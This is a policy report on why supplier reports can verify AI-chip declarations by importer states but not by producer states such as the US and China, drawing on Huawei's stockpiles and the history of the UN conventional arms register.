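# Why supplier reports can check countries that import AI chips but not countries that make them

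## Who makes AI chips and what a supplier report shows

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models and sold with fast memory in the same package. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers. The number of chips in a country roughly limits how large a model anyone can train there and how many copies of it can run. An international agreement on AI might therefore require each state to make a declaration, a formal statement of the chips, factories or data centers it has. Other states would want to check that declaration, and one way is to use supplier reports, which are records of what a company sold or shipped and to whom, provided by the seller or its government. This works best for checking a country that buys its chips abroad. If a country hosts the sellers, the records come from its own companies. The United States and China, the two countries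 that matter most to any such agreement, both host sellers.

### Why an agreement would count chips

A state that limits its own AI development takes a risk if a rival only pretends to do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, starts from this problem and divides verification into two tasks. The first is checking that the computing a state has declared was used as the state claims. The second is checking that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared, which means accounting for the use of every known AI data center and establishing that nobody has a hidden one, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

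Counting chips helps inspectors judge whether a country has a secret data center. Even with full access to the declared sites, they would learn nothing about a site they didn't know existed. But if they knew how many chips the country had acquired and found nearly all of them at the declared sites, few would be left for a secret one.

There are several reasons to count hardware rather than models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, which gives the views of independent scientists, not the UN, says that current techniques cannot reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings for an outside party. Software and data are also easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place. According to the brief, the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, large clusters are hard to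 hide, and computing can be measured, for example in operations per second. The brief also says that few companies make the hardware, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few parties.

No treaty is known to require a declaration of AI chips, so there are only proposals for what one would contain. The board's list of things that states could verify includes the total number of AI chips in use and their energy consumption, computing capability and location. A useful declaration would give the model of chip as well as the number, because chips differ greatly in power. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, announced in 2022. Nvidia's later B200 does more than twice as many calculations per second, so a declaration of 1,000 chips could mean 1,000 units or well over 2,000. The declaration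 might also list the state's fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.

Governments may object to even this much disclosure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other information of strategic value. A threshold that exempts smaller users would ease the burden somewhat. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

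### From design to data center

Nvidia's H200 is a convenient chip to follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it is the most advanced chip China can buy under US license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Nvidia, a Californian company and the largest seller of AI chips, designs the H200 but has no fab of its own. AMD works the same way, and Google designs a family of AI chips used mainly in its own data centers. Nvidia orders the parts and sells the finished product, so it knows how many chips exist and who first bought them. The design files alone don't show how many chips will be made.

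A fab needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, to make AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Its sales records are evidence of what a fab could make, but they don't show how many chips it made.

The Taiwanese company TSMC then makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the chip's calculations. The H200's die is so large that a standard wafer holds only about sixty, some of which will be faulty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

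A logic die is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory layers packaged beside the die. An H200 has six stacks. Three companies make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix, the largest seller in 2025, and Samsung are South Korean and make most of theirs at home. Micron is American but makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the die and the memory on a thin base of silicon that carries the wiring between them. It has done most of this work in Taiwan. In this report, "AI chip" means the packaged product. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries, then build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

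Before an H200 runs in Texas, its memory may be flown from South Korea to Taiwan, the packaged chip may be flown from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico, and the server may be trucked across the US border. Each crossing can leave a record with two governments.

| Step | Main companies | Main places where the work happens | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei |
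| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No equal; SMIC relies on older types of imported machine |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan, with a smaller share in the United States | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Huawei and CXMT, at an early stage |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Domestic packaging companies such as JCET |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Huawei, Inspur |
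| Data centers | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | United States, with sites in many other countries | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance |

China is building its own supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes logic dies for them. Export controls have kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC uses older equipment, which makes advanced dies slower and more expensive to produce. Memory has been another weak point. Huawei used foreign HBM in earlier Ascend chips and announced its own in 2025.

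It is hard to judge from official remarks how far China's own chip supply chain has come. Bessent told reporters, according to The Straits Times, that he saw "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while Chinese companies try to build their own supply, and he guessed that they are "probably many years behind", but he was defending US export policy at the time. The lack of orders matters more for verification than his guess, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys leaves a record with a foreign seller, while a Huawei chip bought in its place may not. President Trump made a similar point in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), saying that if the United States will not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves."

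### Producer states and importer states

An importer state gets all or nearly all of its AI chips from abroad. The United Arab Emirates and most other countries with AI chips are importer states. A producer state hosts companies essential to making AI chips, even if some steps happen elsewhere. The Netherlands is a producer state because it hosts ASML, though AI chips don't have to pass through the country to reach buyers.

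Countries are importers or makers of AI chips to different degrees. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and use most of them, but for many years nearly all of those chips came from fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, with memory largely from South Korea. For checking a declaration, the United States has therefore looked partly like an importer, although TSMC has begun making AI chip wafers in Arizona. China carries out more of the production steps at home, though at lower quality, and still buys machines and some chips from abroad. Taiwan exports most of the AI chips it makes.

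A verifier needs to know whether a state has a chip industry, what share of the chips installed there crossed a border, and at which stage they crossed it. Goods that a state obtains from makers on its own territory, called national production, do not cross a border.

### What a supplier report can show

Checking a declaration against supplier reports is a form of mirror reporting, which compares one state's reported exports with another state's reported imports of the same goods. Economists have long used it on ordinary trade data to look for smuggling and customs fraud. Each shipment should appear in both countries' records, so someone who wants to hide it has to falsify both.

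A declaration of chips is a stock, the number held on a certain day, while supplier reports record a flow. A simple sum connects them:

chips held now = chips held at the last count + imports + national production − exports − chips destroyed

An importer state makes few or no AI chips itself. Suppose such a state declares 60,000 chips, but foreign suppliers report shipping 85,000 to buyers there since the first sale. The state can document that 12,000 of these were re-exported and 3,000 were scrapped. It should then have 70,000, which is 10,000 more than it declared, and it has to explain the difference. For a producer state, the calculation must also include domestic production, which no foreign customs office has recorded.

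The comparison is useful only if the supplier is independent, meaning that the state being checked can neither order it to misreport nor easily persuade it to. A foreign company selling to a small importer state is usually independent in this sense. It has many other customers, its own government regulates it, and it would gain little by lying for one buyer.

Supplier and importer reports can disagree even when both are honest. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January falls in one year for the supplier and the next for the importer. Customs forms may list a server as a computer without recording how many AI chips it contains. Sellers may also record where they sent the invoice rather than where they sent the goods. Nvidia's accounts for its fiscal year 2025 attributed about 18% of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%.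 Anyone who treated the billing figures as deliveries would have greatly overestimated the number of chips sent there. A treaty would have to settle such definitions before the first count, or the parties would argue over bookkeeping.

A supplier report also describes only the sale, and the buyer it names may be a front. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend processor found a die made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. After the sale, the chip may be resold, moved or destroyed. To track it, verifiers would need a chain of custody, a continuous record of where each chip is and who holds it from factory to destruction, with the supplier report as the first entry.

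A delivery address does not show who is using a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can get around checks on hardware shipments by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, the supplier's record will correctly list them in Malaysia, but a count of chips by territory would miss the Chinese company's use of them. Whether China or Malaysia should declare those chips depends on what the agreement is meant to limit.

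### What exists today

Nothing described so far operates as a treaty system. There are proposals, including the two already mentioned, and national export-control records. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, and officials in Washington learn something from each license application about who wants chips and where. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added a rule against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers. It requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The United States keeps these records for its own policy purposes, and no AI agreement requires it to share them. The United States and China also have a dialogue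 on AI, which has so far been about incidents and the control of AI systems.

Chips were left out of that dialogue early on. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent's proposal to Chinese officials in September did not cover chip export controls. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said the planned agenda covered ways of testing advanced models before release, human control and the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not working days before the leaders met.

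The same VOA report covers an agreement that does concern the supply chain, the San Francisco Declaration. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed it and committed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. It is not a declaration in the sense used here. VOA's list of signatories does not include Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML.

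Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without details, KJZZ reported. The White House published the official US account, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), also on November 20. No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed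 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work in practice.

None of the reported outcomes of the Trump-Xi meeting involved counting chips or verifying anyone's holdings. HeadTopics notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

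## The case that producer states would report on themselves

If an agreement did require each state to declare its AI chips once a year, a verifier could check whether the figures balance. The closing stock should equal the opening stock plus production and imports, minus exports and retired chips. Production covers all AI chips finished on the state's territory, including unsold ones, and retired chips are those that have failed or been scrapped. True figures balance by definition, so a dishonest state has to make its false figures balance too. How hard that is depends on how many of the figures someone outside the country can check.

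### Which figures leave a record abroad

A country's imports and exports can be checked against records abroad, because a foreign company and a foreign customs office hold the matching papers. Smuggling makes these records incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, separately estimates the Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of US export controls, because its figures for China's official purchases leave them out.

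Nothing comparable exists for chips that a state makes and keeps. Chips are also retired inside data centers or recycling plants, where other countries cannot see it happen.

A verifier with supplier reports going back to the first sale can reconstruct an importer state's opening stock year by year, because every chip in it came from abroad. A producer state's opening stock includes chips that it made and kept in earlier years, so any doubt about those years makes the total uncertain too.

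Huawei's stockpile illustrates how many chips a producer state could leave out of its reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a similar figure of about 3 million, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips at two dies each. TSMC knows how many dies it shipped, but not how many Huawei has since packaged, spoiled or stored. If an agreement had taken effect at the start of 2025, China could have understated its opening stock of finished chips by hundreds of thousands without contradicting TSMC's records.

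### An importer and a producer

The next two cases are invented, with round numbers and no smuggling.

Suppose an importer state declares 80,000 chips, but its foreign suppliers report that they have shipped 100,000 there since the first sale. The state has to explain the other 20,000. Some explanations are innocent, since Epoch AI points out that chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that installing the chips in a data center can take weeks or months more. If the state answers that 5,000 chips are still with an assembler abroad, 7,000 went to a neighboring country and 8,000 are scrap, the assembler has inventory records, the neighbor's customs office should have an entry for the 7,000, and inspectors can ask to see the scrap. The state may still be lying about some of this, but other people can test its answers.

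A producer state makes 1,000,000 chips in the agreement's first year, starting from nothing. It exports 300,000 and keeps 700,000, of which it hides 50,000.

| | True figure | Declared figure | Foreign record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 | None |
| Production | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | None |
| Imports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exports | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Retired chips | 0 | 0 | None |
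| Closing stock | 700,000 | 650,000 | None |

The declared figures add up and match every foreign record, so no discrepancy gives anyone grounds to ask questions.

The state could hide any number of chips up to 700,000 in the same way, not only 50,000. If it hides *h* chips, it subtracts *h* from both its reported production and its reported closing stock, and the two changes cancel. The foreign records show only that the state made at least the 300,000 chips it exported.

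The state could also falsify a figure other than production. It could declare all 1,000,000 chips and claim that 50,000 had failed and been scrapped, which would give the same closing stock of 650,000. It could also move hidden chips into the declared stock later. If it makes another 1,000,000 chips the next year and declares 1,050,000, that year's account balances too.

A Chinese commentator noticed this difference in 2021, in a dispute unrelated to any treaty. The US Commerce Department had asked semiconductor companies around the world for supply-chain information by November 8. According to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, the Beijing-based technology analyst Xiang Ligang wrote that the answers could help the United States "accurately strike" Chinese companies that order advanced chips from manufacturers overseas. He later said that Washington would still not learn the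 details of how China's own semiconductor companies were progressing. Xiang was commenting for a Chinese audience on sanctions and technical progress, not numbers of chips, but he too thought that foreign suppliers' records would expose their customers while revealing little about companies that supply their own country.

### Why a domestic supplier is not an independent source

The company that made the missing 50,000 chips knows about them, so an agreement could require its sales records. But the company is not an independent source, because a government has many ways to command or persuade a company on its own territory.

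The simplest way for a state to keep chips out of its suppliers' reports is to order secrecy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. US agencies attach secrecy rules to classified contracts, and employees who break them can go to prison. The company may not even have to lie. If a ministry buys 50,000 chips under a classified contract and the reporting form asks for commercial sales, the company can truthfully leave those chips out. Governments have ordinary reasons for such purchases. Amazon, for instance, runs separate cloud regions for the US government's secret and top-secret work, and the US government would be reluctant to tell China how many chips are in them.

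The government would probably also handle the reports before any foreigner saw them. Treaties bind states, so companies would normally report to a national authority, which would compile the declaration, much as governments compile their own entries for the UN arms register. An official could remove 50,000 chips from the declaration without the company's knowledge. A foreign verifier would see a total and would have to trust that it included everything the companies had reported.

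Persuasion may work where a government would rather not give orders. Nvidia needs US export licenses to sell its better chips in China. In 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American company with its own fabs. Chinese state-backed funds are among the main shareholders of SMIC, and Huawei depends on Beijing's support to replace the foreign technology it can't get because of US controls. Each of these companies therefore has strong reasons to do its government a favor, though none of this is evidence that any of them has falsified a production record.

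The argument applies to both countries, even though the United States still looks partly like an importer. As TSMC moves more of its work to Arizona, the United States makes chips it would otherwise have imported. An agreement that collected reports from sellers would also get most of the American figures from Nvidia, a domestic supplier wherever TSMC makes its chips.

Even honest companies may have incomplete records. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, surveyed companies about the older types of chip in their products. It found that 44% could not tell whether their products contained any chips from fabs run by Chinese companies, while 38% said they did and 17% could rule it out. These companies were far down the supply chain, and older chips are often so cheap that nobody traces them. Nvidia surely keeps better track of a product that sells for tens of thousands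 of dollars. Still, a government that wants to make an accurate declaration can't assume its companies already have every figure it needs.

Outside researchers' estimates would be only a partly independent check on a producer state's declaration. Epoch AI builds its figures for chip ownership from companies' earnings statements, analysts' estimates and media reports, and for most owners it starts from revenue that Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom has published. If Chinese officials compared a US declaration with Epoch AI's estimate, they would largely be comparing two sets of figures from the same chipmakers. The published revenue still has some value as evidence, because the companies reported it to investors before any agreement gave them a reason to distort it. Revenue figures published once an agreement was expected would be weaker evidence, because the companies could by then have such a reason.

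### Chips that nobody sells

An arm's-length sale, meaning one between unrelated companies, provides a modest check even when both are in the same country. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records revenue and Microsoft records an asset. They negotiate over the price, pay different auditors, and would each notice if the other's count was wrong. A government that wanted to remove the chips from the record would need both companies to cooperate.

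That check is mostly unavailable for Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), because Google decides how many to order, receives them and installs them. No outside buyer has purchase records that a verifier could compare with Google's. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its computing among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers, so an outsider can't infer the size of the whole fleet from any one customer's use either.

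Google does still buy its TPUs from Broadcom, an American company that helps to develop them. Broadcom reports revenue from this work, and Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate how many TPUs Google has. This method is less direct than counting sales, because an analyst has to estimate how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs and what Google pays for each type, and an error in either figure changes the chip count. Broadcom is also subject to the same government as Google, so a Chinese verifier who used its books would still be relying on an American record.

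This matters more because such chips are not rare. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also designed AI chips for their own use. They all still buy from Nvidia, and Google has begun to sell TPUs. Anthropic, an AI company, planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. If a company like Anthropic takes delivery of the chips, its books provide a second record of them, but there is no such record if Google only rents out computing time.

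Huawei could bring more of its supply chain in-house than Google has. It already equips its own data centers with its own Ascend chips, as Tom's Hardware notes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says Huawei is building its own fabs and working with SMIC on manufacturing technology. The Ascend 950PR, planned for 2026, uses memory that Huawei developed itself, according to Epoch AI. If all of this succeeds, a single company could design a chip, make the die, supply the memory, build the server and run the data center. The chip would have no outside buyer, and few of its main parts would come from outside suppliers. Huawei still relies on SMIC for most of its dies, but SMIC is also a Chinese company.

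### Whether Washington and Beijing would believe each other's makers

The doubt about producers' records came up in an online discussion of a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt suggested that the United States and China could each agree to destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reached a certain capability level. He thought this was probably worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which would let both countries keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. But the destruction of a chip is easy to verify, while it is hard to confirm that a working chip isn't helping to build a more capable model.

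A fraction is only meaningful if each side knows roughly how many chips the other has. The optimistic view in the discussion was that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the total to within 5%. On this view, neither country was likely to start hiding chips until late, so normal business records would exist, and the two governments could add to them by showing each other the chips they held during the negotiations.

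A commenter found this plausible but was not confident of it. The commenter cited IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which gives two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that differ by 50%, and wrote that the true numbers might become clear if both governments wanted them to. But China could reasonably distrust production records that American chipmakers had written and handed over themselves, and the United States could distrust Chinese records for the same reason. Time pressure would make the problem worse.

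The word "rational" matters because Chinese officials would not have to think that Nvidia was lying, only to see that its records would look the same if it were. American officials reading Huawei's figures would be in the same position. The remark came from one person in an informal discussion, and neither government is known to have said anything similar about production records. The public evidence of distrust mainly concerns whether the chips themselves are safe to use.

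In December 2024, four Chinese industry associations said American chips were no longer safe and reliable and urged Chinese companies to be cautious about buying them, according to Global Times' *Why are American chips 'no longer safe and reliable'?* (2024). The United States had announced new export controls on more than 140 Chinese companies the day before, so the statements were at least partly retaliation.

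A more relevant episode came the following summer, when Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025) described how US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to find out whether buyers were diverting them to China. China's state news agency Xinhua called this the instinct of a "surveillance empire". The trackers had nothing to do with how many chips American companies made, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the US government is willing to act covertly in the chip trade. The operation also suggests that US officials didn't think shipping papers were enough to show where the chips had gone.

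Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. A producer's records don't meet that standard unless a rival can tell whether they are still accurate when the producer has decided to cheat.

### What a self-report is still worth

Reports from domestic companies may still be worth having, because it is harder for a government to falsify a detailed declaration every year than to stay silent. The people who sign false records take a legal risk, many employees would have to cooperate, and later evidence might contradict the figures the state has put on record.

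An American executive who cheated on the company's own account, hiding 50,000 chips from the US government as well as from China, would risk prosecution. A national reporting law would help Washington catch such cheating, which is useful because an agreement has to restrain companies as well as states. The law gives much less protection when the government itself is behind the deception, since the same government decides whom to prosecute. US law already allows for something like this. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but it lifts liability from a company that acts on a written national security directive from an agency head with the president's authority. President George W. Bush gave that authority to the director of national intelligence in 2006. In China, Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, so it has no outside shareholders to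 mislead.

The number of accomplices the state would need depends on where it hides the chips. It might need few in the fab. If each chip has two large dies, and a wafer holds about sixty dies, half of them faulty, then 50,000 chips would take about 3,300 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced production lines will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so this would be less than 1% of a year's output at that rate. The engineers could do their normal work without knowing that someone planned to leave some of the chips out of a report.

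Running the chips would involve many more people. Fifty thousand H200s draw up to 35 megawatts, and Epoch AI puts a data center's total power use at roughly twice that of its chips, so the site would use up to about 70 megawatts. Builders, electricians, the power company and the operating staff would all know that the site existed, though a classified site could keep most of them from learning what was in it. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programs is unclear because it depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". Whether a false declaration stays secret depends on the same things. A larger scheme needs more people to keep quiet, but a state that can choose loyal staff and punish leaks can involve more people before someone is likely to talk.

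The last advantage, that a declaration can later be shown to be false, has a good precedent. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The agency analyzed samples from the site and found signs of several operations. Because North Korea had given specific figures, inspectors could check them against the samples, and the mismatch led them to demand access to two more sites. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would give such a demand more force.

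But the inspectors had samples. If they had received only records from the North Korean laboratory that did the work, those records would have repeated the state's claim. Similarly, an inspector's count or a leaked production log showing 1,000,000 chips would contradict the 950,000 declared by the producer state in the invented example, but a report from its own chipmaker would give the same 950,000.

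## How the UN arms register left national production out

Governments faced a similar problem earlier with conventional weapons. The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after the Gulf War had shown what arsenal a country could build up by buying abroad. Since 1993, governments have sent the register yearly figures on seven categories of heavy weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, and the UN publishes their reports. For most of that time, governments have argued over whether countries that make their own weapons should report as much as countries that buy them.

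### A request and an invitation

In the founding resolution, the Assembly called upon all members to report their imports and exports, but only invited them to add background information on national production and on their military holdings, meaning the weapons they already had. The wording has changed little since. By 2019 the Assembly "requested" figures on transfers, meaning imports and exports, and "invited" the rest from "states in a position to do so", as Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman explain in *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (2020), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both kinds of reporting are voluntary, but a government can leave out its national production and still do everything the UN asked, whereas leaving out its imports makes its report incomplete.

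The Assembly meant this difference to be temporary. It issued the invitation "pending the expansion of the Register" and asked for a report in 1992 on how to add holdings and national production at an early date. Groups of government experts have reviewed the register every few years since then, and any of them could have recommended the change. The 1994 group discussed the register's development at length but agreed on none of the proposals, according to a later group's report (United Nations, 2000). *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) describes a similar failure in 1997, when the experts put the question off to a future review. The 1997 group did get the UN to publish the background information that states sent in. Before that, the UN kept it in a filing cabinet at its New York headquarters, according to *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (Chalmers and Greene, 1999).

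Later expert groups also failed to put national production on the same basis as transfers. In 2000 the experts heard a proposal to work toward including it so that the register would be more balanced. In 2016 they examined a proposal to request production figures on the same basis as transfers. Every group since 1994 had considered some such upgrade, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article by two consultants to the 2022 group, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The only resulting change was a reference form, recommended by the 2022 group, for governments that choose to report national production.

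An AI agreement could stall in the same way if it covered imported chips first and left national production for a later round. Producer states would have to agree to the later round when they already had everyone else's figures from the first.

### The complaint about unequal treatment

Some states consider the register "inherently discriminatory" because it reveals more about countries that import arms than about countries that make them. Government experts reported this view in a United Nations (2016) report, when they considered possible reasons for the fall in participation. They wrote that states supplied by their own industries "did not have to provide the same degree of transparency" as states that depend on imports. They did not name the states that had complained. Their group included officials from China, Russia, the United States, France and Britain, which all have large arms industries,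 and from Nigeria, Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago.

The 2019 group went a little further and encouraged states to report national production. SIPRI quotes its reasoning that "countries producing their own weapons should be held to the same standard of transparency" as countries that buy abroad. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019), China, Russia, the United States, France, Germany and Britain all had experts in the group. But Wezeman and colleagues report that the group could not agree to recommend a change in the rules, so producers remained free not to report what they made for themselves.

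The complaint is partly about fairness, but leaving out national production also makes the register less useful for spotting military buildups. Suppose two rival countries each add 200 tanks in a year. The first buys them from Germany, so both it and Germany should report the sale. The second builds its tanks at home and truthfully reports no imports. The register would show a buildup only in the first country. An AI agreement that copied this design would record the United Arab Emirates' purchases from Nvidia in detail but miss the Huawei chips installed in China.

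Few governments have accepted the invitation to report national production. The 2016 experts found that an average of 21 states a year had done so in 2008–2011, but only 10 a year in 2012–2015. For 2018, Wezeman and colleagues counted 43 reports of any kind from the UN's 193 members, and only nine of these covered national production. For 2021, UNIDIR put the number at four, out of 40 reports that had arrived by the end of August 2022.

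Reporting in general has also declined. SIPRI counted 39 reports for 2020, compared with more than 110 a year in the early 2000s. Missing production data matters only when it comes from producers. Most of the 23 states that reported only transfers for 2018 had no industry able to make most of these weapons, so they had little or no national production to report.

### What sellers' reports show about silent buyers

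When a buyer doesn't report, much less information is lost, because the seller may report the same weapons. SIPRI attributes 90% of the volume of arms exports in 2015–2019 to ten countries, and all of them except France reported their exports for 2018. Wezeman and colleagues conclude that exporters' reports could largely reveal what import-dependent countries had acquired, even if many of those countries reported nothing. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives an estimate that the register captures about 90% of the volume of the global arms trade.

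In the Middle East in the 1990s, for example, Egypt, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not reporting, but their main suppliers were. Chalmers and Greene could therefore use the suppliers' figures to draw a fairly accurate picture of the region's imports. In 1997 alone, exporters reported sending the region 484 tanks, 1,463 armored combat vehicles and 28 combat aircraft. The same method worked in sub-Saharan Africa, where no state had yet reported importing a major weapon, but exporters had reported sales to Angola, Botswana, Cameroon, Eritrea, Rwanda and Sudan.

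This supports the claim that other countries can check an importer through its suppliers, but only if the suppliers report accurately. Wezeman and colleagues warn that their inference requires more accurate and complete reports than arms exporters provide. SIPRI's researchers follow public sources on the arms trade and find deliveries that governments left out of their reports, including some the governments had announced elsewhere. Occasionally a report includes more weapons than other sources suggest.

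Exporters' and importers' reports often disagreed even when both were honest. In 1997 exporters listed 152 transfers, 96 of them to countries that had also filed reports. Only 40 of those 96 (42%) matched the importer's report. For American exports, the rate was 18%. Hungary, for instance, reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus, but Belarus reported no exports to Hungary. Chalmers and Greene blame clerical mistakes, different readings of the weapon categories and different national definitions of when a transfer takes place. The experts who met in 2000 also pointed to the lack of a common definition. With so many innocent mismatches, one caused by a hidden shipment would not have stood out.

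A perfect match between buyer and supplier reports can also mislead. Chalmers and Greene noticed that Iran's reports always agreed exactly with those its suppliers had already submitted. If Iran was copying them, its figures added no information. An agreement on AI chips could reduce this problem by requiring buyers and sellers to submit their figures at the same time, before seeing each other's, though they could still agree on a false number in advance.

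Many reports also give too little detail to show how strong a military is. Of the 18 states that reported their holdings for 2018, only 12 described the weapons. The others gave totals by category, and one category can include both old and modern tanks. A declaration that lists AI chips without specifying the chip models would have the same problem.

### How an import becomes national production

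A country can disappear from exporters' reports without buying fewer foreign weapons if it switches to licensed production, in which a foreign company lets a local factory make or assemble the company's designs.

Suppose a country orders 300 tanks from abroad. If they all arrive complete, the seller's government reports 300 exports, and the buyer should report 300 imports. If the contract instead lets the buyer assemble 250 of them in its own factory from foreign drawings and parts, the seller's government reports only 50 exports. The buyer's army still gets 300 tanks, but 250 of them count as national production, which the buyer is only invited to report to the register.

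UNIDIR describes this as a growing weakness, because SIPRI's data show many states turning to licensed production and technology transfers. India, for example, received its first Su-30MKI fighters complete from Russia and then built most of the fleet at home under license.

The foreign company may still know how many weapons the local factory has built, since it may supply their engines or collect a royalty on each one. The register has no place to report that number. Its form has a remarks column where a state can note that a transfer came from joint production, but the column helps only if there is a transfer to report.

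A state could do the same with AI chips by importing logic dies and high-bandwidth memory and packaging them at home. A register of finished chips would then show no imports. Huawei's stockpile of dies from TSMC would not have appeared in such a register. If a foreign company built a fab in the buyer's country, the change from import to national production would happen at an even earlier step. An agreement would therefore have to specify which parts must be reported, as well as how to count finished chips.

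### Why states resisted an upgrade

Secrecy is probably the most serious objection. The 2016 experts recognized that information on holdings raised "security sensitivities" for some states. Production figures can be sensitive for the same reason, since a rival who added them up over many years could estimate much of a producer's stock. A country that buys its weapons has less to protect, because its suppliers may already have published the numbers. According to Chalmers and Greene, China objected more broadly in the register's early years, arguing that even the existing requirements were almost too burdensome and could threaten its national security.

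Secrecy can be defensive. A country with few missiles may deter a stronger neighbor only as long as the neighbor doesn't know how few it has. The same could be true of a state that has fallen behind in AI and wants to hide how little computing capacity it has.

A government that opposed the upgrade could also point out that when the Assembly created the register in 1991, it gave reasons for concern about arms transfers in particular, including their effects on regions in conflict, economic development and illegal trafficking. An exporting government can refuse a sale, so publicity about sales may encourage restraint. But the Assembly also wanted to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of arms, and domestic production can contribute to those as easily as imports can.

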